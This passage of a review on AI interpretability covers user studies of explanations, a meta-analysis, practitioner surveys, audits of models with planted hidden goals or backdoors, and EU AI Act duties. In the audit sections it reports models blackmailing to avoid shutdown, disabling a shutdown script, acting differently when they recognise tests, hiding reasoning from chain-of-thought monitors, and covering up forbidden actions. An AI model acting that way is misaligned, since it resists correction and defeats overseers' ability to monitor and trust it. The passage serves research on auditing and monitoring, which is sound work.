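| BagNet (scores for small regions) | 76% | 58% | 18 points |
| ProtoPNet (similar image patches) | 73% | 54% | 20 points |
| ProtoTree (decision tree of image patches) | 66% | 63% | 3 points |

The study attributes the high belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But no group did the task without explanations, so people may just have been inclined to say yes. The last column is more informative, because an explanation that helps people judge predictions should make them believe right ones much more often than wrong ones. With GradCAM and ProtoTree, people believed right predictions only slightly more often.

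In a second task, participants had to choose the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With GradCAM heat maps, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the model's first choice was right. When it was wrong, and people most needed help, they chose correctly only 26% of the time, barely better than guessing.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this experiment treated prototype methods unfairly because it hid the similarity scores and grouped the patches by class, neither of which the models do. Those changes may partly explain the low scores. But the researchers had simplified the explanations because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and few people could follow that many, even though the model is interpretable by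 design.

### The pooled effect of explanations

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, so it helps to combine them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which participants made decisions that were either right or wrong. He excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of help, because practice could affect the results.

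The effect is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' accuracy varies. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
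| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

The first row gives the combined benefit of the advice and the explanation. The second gives only what the explanation adds, which would be less than one percentage point in the example above, so most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice. A company that only compared people who had both advice and explanations with people who had no help could easily credit the explanations with an improvement that the advice had produced.

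The small added effect may not be real. It was largest, at 0.28, in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that did not describe how they assigned people to groups. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A test for missing unfavourable studies found no sign of any.

The results also varied more than chance would explain. About half of the variation in the second comparison reflected real differences between studies, although most of this came from five unusual results. The type of explanation did not account for the variation, as the effects of feature attribution (0.11), examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not differ significantly.

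Such a small effect also helps explain why single experiments disagree. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. An experiment with 100 people in each group, like Bansal and colleagues', can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. Many experiments with no significant result were too small to find a benefit of 0.09.

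The pooled number includes some groups without explanations that saw the AI's confidence and others that did not. It measures accuracy, not speed or what people learn over time. Haag also left out prediction tests, so the result concerns how well people decide rather than how well they understand the model.

### When explanations helped and when they misled

Explanations should help most when they contain something people do not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this idea to reanalyse two older experiments. In an experiment on detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with reviews, the explanations contained little useful information beyond what participants had already worked out. For example, most people can tell whether a beer review is positive without having the word "delicious"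 highlighted. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

Several experiments in Haag's collection fit this account, since explanations helped people with subjects that few lay people know much about. Explanations improved decisions about whether mushrooms were edible, and pictures of similar mushrooms helped most. Pictures of similar bees also helped people identify species of wild bee, especially in difficult images, although participants then tended to trust the AI blindly. The pattern is only rough, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

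Other experiments in the collection found that explanations did harm. People checking online comments for toxic content missed more of it when the AI explained its predictions. In an investment game, explanations changed how participants weighed facts about borrowers and sometimes led them to accept wrong predictions. In a third experiment, explanations generally improved decisions about loans but also brought participants' decisions closer to the AI's biases. Judged by average accuracy alone, that last result would be a success, even though the biases would be unfair to some applicants.

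*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder for them to judge a system's performance.

### Explanations from language models

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked, though these justifications may not be faithful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 online participants that tested how such justifications affect people's judgement. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared with real chatbots. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

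| Theta's response | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

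Explanations raised overall accuracy slightly, from about 45% to 48%, because they increased agreement more for right answers than for wrong ones. Sources alone raised accuracy to 53%. Explanations from a language model that is nearly always right could therefore make people more accurate on average but worse at catching the model's remaining errors, which is a bad result if their job is to catch errors.

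Participants' ratings were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 on average, whether the explanation supported a right answer or a wrong one. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. One contradictory response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three responses contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

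Showing people a model's reasoning may also lead them to neglect knowledge that the model lacks, according to *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025). Because the raw chain of thought from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was too long, participants read short first-person texts that a language model had written from it to support Gemini's decision. One version gave three reasons, in the style of someone working out the problem on the spot. The original reasoning, with its false starts and doubts, might affect people differently from these edited and rather persuasive texts.

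### Who takes part, and for how long

Most of the evidence from these experiments comes from crowd workers and students. They are easy to recruit, and one of the HIVE studies cost $70 for 50 people. But they gain or lose little by their answers, and many may skim an explanation that a doctor would read closely, so some researchers pay for accuracy. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earn 25 cents each time they correctly judge whether an AI has solved a science or mathematics problem. The AI is wrong on four of the eight problems, so anyone who trusts every answer earns half the bonus.

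Experts do not necessarily benefit more from explanations than laypeople do. Haag's collection includes two studies on diagnosing neurological disorders, one with members of the public and one with medical participants. Explanations did not consistently improve accuracy, and participants who found the AI more explainable seemed to make worse decisions.

Most of these experiments also lasted less than half an hour. Someone who works with a system for months may learn when its explanations are misleading, or may stop reading them, and researchers cannot observe either change in a single short session.

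Experiments with experts matter most in healthcare, but usable ones are scarce. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in the last stage of screening. It excluded 84 because they contained no user study, 39 because they did not evaluate the explanation itself, and 18 because the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical training who had to predict breast cancer. After further exclusions, 82 remained. The review uses these to develop guidelines for what future studies should measure. According to the review, the practical value of explanation methods in healthcare is still unproven.

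## How practitioners, AI companies and regulators use interpretability

Few participants in those experiments used explanations in their own work. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who did, and asked each to describe a recent project that involved an explanation method. Of these, 76.5% said the method had helped significantly or moderately, but far fewer had tested their explanations in a way that could have proved them wrong.

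### What practitioners do

Feature attribution was by far the most common type of method, used by 70.6% of respondents. The 24 mentions of it covered 16 techniques, so respondents had not settled on a standard tool. The table shows some of the other answers. Respondents could often choose more than one.

| Topic | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand patterns in data | 58.8% |
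| | Increase trust | 58.8% |
| | Debug the model | 52.9% |
| | Comply with regulations | 8.8% |
| Reason for choosing the method | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |
| How they checked the explanations | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | Used quantitative measures | 35.3% |
| | Ran a user study | 11.8% |
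| Difficulties | Did not know how to check quality | 44.1% |
| | Struggled to explain the results to end users | 44.1% |
| | Could not fit explanations into their workflow | 38.2% |

Another 23.5% said they had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it. Even the most common check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge, mainly tests plausibility.

Three-quarters of the respondents found explanations helpful, even though nearly half did not know how to check them. An unchecked explanation can still help a developer debug a model by suggesting where to look. If SHAP gives the highest score to a patient's record number, the developer can look for the mistake in the data, and will find it whether or not the other scores are accurate. Someone who wants to increase trust has no such check, because an unfaithful explanation can increase trust as well as a faithful one can.

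With a sample of only 34 people, the true share who found explanations helpful could easily be anywhere between 60% and 88%, even if the sample had been random. It was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. They also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood and misused. The reported difficulties are probably more reliable than the reported benefits, since enthusiasts had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

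In an earlier study, published in 2020, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at organisations that used machine learning. They found that most explanations in use served engineers debugging models, and few reached the people whom the models affected. The two studies asked different people different questions, so they cannot show a trend. But debugging was still a common goal in the later survey, and explaining results to end users was still one of the two most common difficulties.

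### Audits with a planted flaw

Companies that develop language models also use interpretability to audit them, which means investigating whether a model has goals or habits that its developers did not intend. In a real audit, nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers therefore practise on models with a flaw that they have planted:

1. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal.
2. Auditors who do not know the goal investigate the model with a fixed set of tools.
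3. The auditors report what they think is wrong and why.
4. The researchers compare the report with the flaw they planted, and compare the success of auditors who had different tools.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI agents as auditors of a deliberately misaligned model that Marks and colleagues had built for an earlier study. Some agents could use a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into text. They were better at finding the root cause of the misalignment than agents with baseline tools.

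They could also succeed without the training data that had produced the flaw, whereas agents in earlier work had needed it. This matters because an auditor who can search the data may find the texts from which the model learned its hidden goal, and then hardly needs to look inside the model. An outside auditor is unlikely to have that data.

The comparison is more convincing than a collection of examples because the right answer was known. But it covers only one model with one planted goal, and an auditor could beat the baselines and still not be reliable enough to declare a model safe. Flaws that arise by accident during training may also be harder to find than planted ones.

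Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that don't rely on autoencoders. They compared each neuron of a modified model with the same neuron in the original, and used these comparisons to find the trained behaviour from the model's parameters. Their test models included some with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger, and some that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. Auditors need access to the model from before the modification to use this approach.

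Auditors also have to work out which of several similar internal features causes a behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes a fictional scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognised this as a test and refused. When researchers strengthened several desperation-related features with similar descriptions, one at a time, only one made the model resort to blackmail.

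They could have guessed which one from the later features it influenced, because these concerned acting on desperation, while the other candidates influenced features for discussing it. A broader test used ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to do so. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. It scored 0.46 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, and 0.36 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and its later connections. Researchers commonly use activating texts to label features, but descriptions based only on these texts were little better than guessing at this task.

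### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their autoencoders in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One investigation concerned early versions of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka.

The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so that word probably did not cause the Russian answer. The researchers examined four more cases, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it.

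This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, so the model had learned to answer some English prompts in other languages. These examples strongly support the explanation because they exist whether or not the autoencoder described the model's internal state correctly.

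#### Awareness of being tested

The audit also found signs that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. This can make a safety test misleading, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

Nobody can check directly whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measurements varied as they should. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for conversations with real users. The mentions became less frequent when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic.

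Both results suggest that the descriptions reflect how artificial an input looks. They are weaker evidence that the model concluded it was being tested, or that this conclusion affected its behaviour. The activations may simply contain traces of an artificial style, which the verbaliser describes as suspicion. The measurements are therefore better for comparing two sets of prompts than for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested.

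Interpretability researchers had already tackled the same problem in Anthropic's earlier audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising the tests. The researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

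This is better evidence that awareness of testing affects behaviour, because the researchers intervened and saw the behaviour change. It also shows that the 0% was misleading. But the 8% doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users, because the tests deliberately create temptations, and the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and may have affected the model in other ways.

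#### What a developer's report can show

A developer's case report can show that a method has led to at least one real discovery. The language-switching case is a good example, because it traced the problem to a fault in the training data that Anthropic could correct. The work was also done on a large commercial model, whereas much academic research uses small ones.

Such a report cannot show how often the method fails without stating how many suspicions the autoencoder prompted, how many of them proved false and how many problems it missed. Unlike the planted-flaw test, the case studies also do not compare what auditors find with and without the autoencoder. The auditors might have traced the Russian replies to the faulty data without it by searching for examples with mismatched languages, which requires no access to activations.

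Anthropic also has an interest in presenting its methods and models favourably, and outsiders can't check its account of Opus 4.6 against the model's activations or training data. Lek and colleagues could test the autoencoders Anthropic released for open models, but outside auditors would need similar access to commercial models to check the findings about those.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

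Audits like these helped persuade two leading interpretability teams to change their goals. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

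Nanda and colleagues judged that interpretability had produced useful tools from a very incomplete understanding of models, and that near-complete understanding was still far out of reach. They also thought researchers could easily fool themselves about their progress. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but later realized that nobody knew what a better score meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests such as detecting harmful requests, where SAEs did poorly. They still consider SAEs useful for open-ended discovery.

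The team now measures its progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. For example, a team that wants to detect deception in future models could test whether its method finds a hidden goal in a current one. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a poor proxy can mislead. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test and miss real deception.

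Some researchers also advise trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers found another explanation without examining the model's activations. Its chain of thought showed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

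That shortcut works only while a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its own aims, partly because written reasoning now shows less of what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations.

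Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what led the model to act, and they may not be able to learn this from its outputs alone. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from their training.

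Nanda's and Lindsey's teams agree on the need for practical results but differ in how they work. Nanda and colleagues encourage most researchers to set a time limit on open-ended exploration, with a check after about two weeks. They say Lindsey's team follows its curiosity for longer and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm a finding at the end.

### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer

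Some researchers think this change of direction is a mistake. In a reply to Nanda and colleagues, one commenter argued that nobody can predict the practical benefits of the most important scientific breakthroughs, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by how it would change the world within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and want part of the field to continue it, but they say researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

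*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects instead that researchers judge methods that examine a model's internals by the same score as methods that use only its outputs, even though the former require more resources. Researchers then keep the methods that improve the score, even if those methods add nothing to anyone's understanding. This risk is real but depends on the task. Finding a planted goal and explaining its cause requires some understanding of the model, whereas detecting harmful text may not.

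Researchers also have a practical reason to want a fuller understanding of models. Auditors can find a dangerous goal, but if they find none, they may just have looked in the wrong place. To rule such goals out, researchers would need an account of the model complete enough to reveal any that exist. None of the methods that either company uses comes close to providing one.

Recent evidence on neurons, which appeared after Nanda and colleagues wrote, weakens their case for pessimism about complete understanding. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main function, researchers can study the network itself and avoid the reconstruction errors of SAEs. Cammarata wants AI agents to run the experiments quickly and at large scale. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering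 with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Lindsey announced Anthropic's new priorities after this evidence had appeared, including supportive results from Anthropic's own fellowship programme, so Anthropic did not reverse the change in response to better results on neurons. Keeping the new priorities seems reasonable while the descriptions cover neurons one at a time and the safety problems already exist. But the ambitious approach can meet the pragmatists' standard if its supporters choose a demanding proxy task, such as replacing many neurons at once with simulated ones.

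### What the EU AI Act requires

Few of the practitioners surveyed were trying to comply with regulations, but European law now explicitly requires some explanations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its main explanation requirements concern "high-risk" systems, which include certain regulated products that need outside safety assessment (Annex I) and uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring.

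Sovrano and colleagues found three sets of duties in the Act:

- Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider must prepare technical documentation that covers the system's design, logic and performance. This mainly calls for global explanations, written before anyone uses the system.
- Under Articles 13 and 14, the provider must give the organisation that uses the system instructions on its abilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs and how people should oversee it.
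- Under Article 86, an organisation that uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must give those affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected borrower could use the explanation to contest the decision.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, most duties on Annex III systems would start on 2 August 2026, and those on regulated products on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

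The Act does not prescribe SHAP, counterfactuals or any other method. To find out which methods might help, Sovrano and colleagues translated each set of duties into required properties and combined these with their ratings of ten methods. For Article 86, the required properties were faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP's average ratings, out of 5, were 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for brevity. Dividing each rating by 5 and averaging the results gives SHAP a compliance score of 0.80.

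The table includes scores for DiCE and LIME calculated from the same ratings and formula. The Anchors method produces short if-then rules, RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a set of rules, and partial dependence plots (PDPs) show how the model's average output changes with one feature.

| Duty | Highest scores | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation to the person affected (Article 86) | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 | DiCE 0.67, LIME 0.40 |
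| Instructions and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 | |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 | DiCE and LIME excluded because they explain only single predictions |

Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance, and a score of 0.80 does not mean that an explanation is 80% legal. Even a method that lacks a property entirely gets a rating of 1, which counts as 0.2.

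SHAP's lead depends heavily on its two perfect ratings for faithfulness, which apply only to exact Shapley values and seem generous even for those. If both ratings fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. The rankings did not change when Sovrano and colleagues varied the weights of the legal requirements, but that test could not reveal errors in the ratings themselves.

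The rating of 4 for SHAP's resistance to manipulation is also hard to reconcile with Slack and colleagues' successful attacks on SHAP. This weakness matters more in a legal dispute than in debugging, because a lender may have a reason to hide discrimination.

An accurate list of SHAP scores would meet only part of Article 86's requirements. A rejected borrower also needs to know whether the model made the decision or only advised a loan officer, and needs the scores explained in words they understand. Sovrano and colleagues did not assess how explanations are presented, although many practitioners struggle to explain results to end users. The researchers plan to test their own scores on real systems with legal and technical experts.
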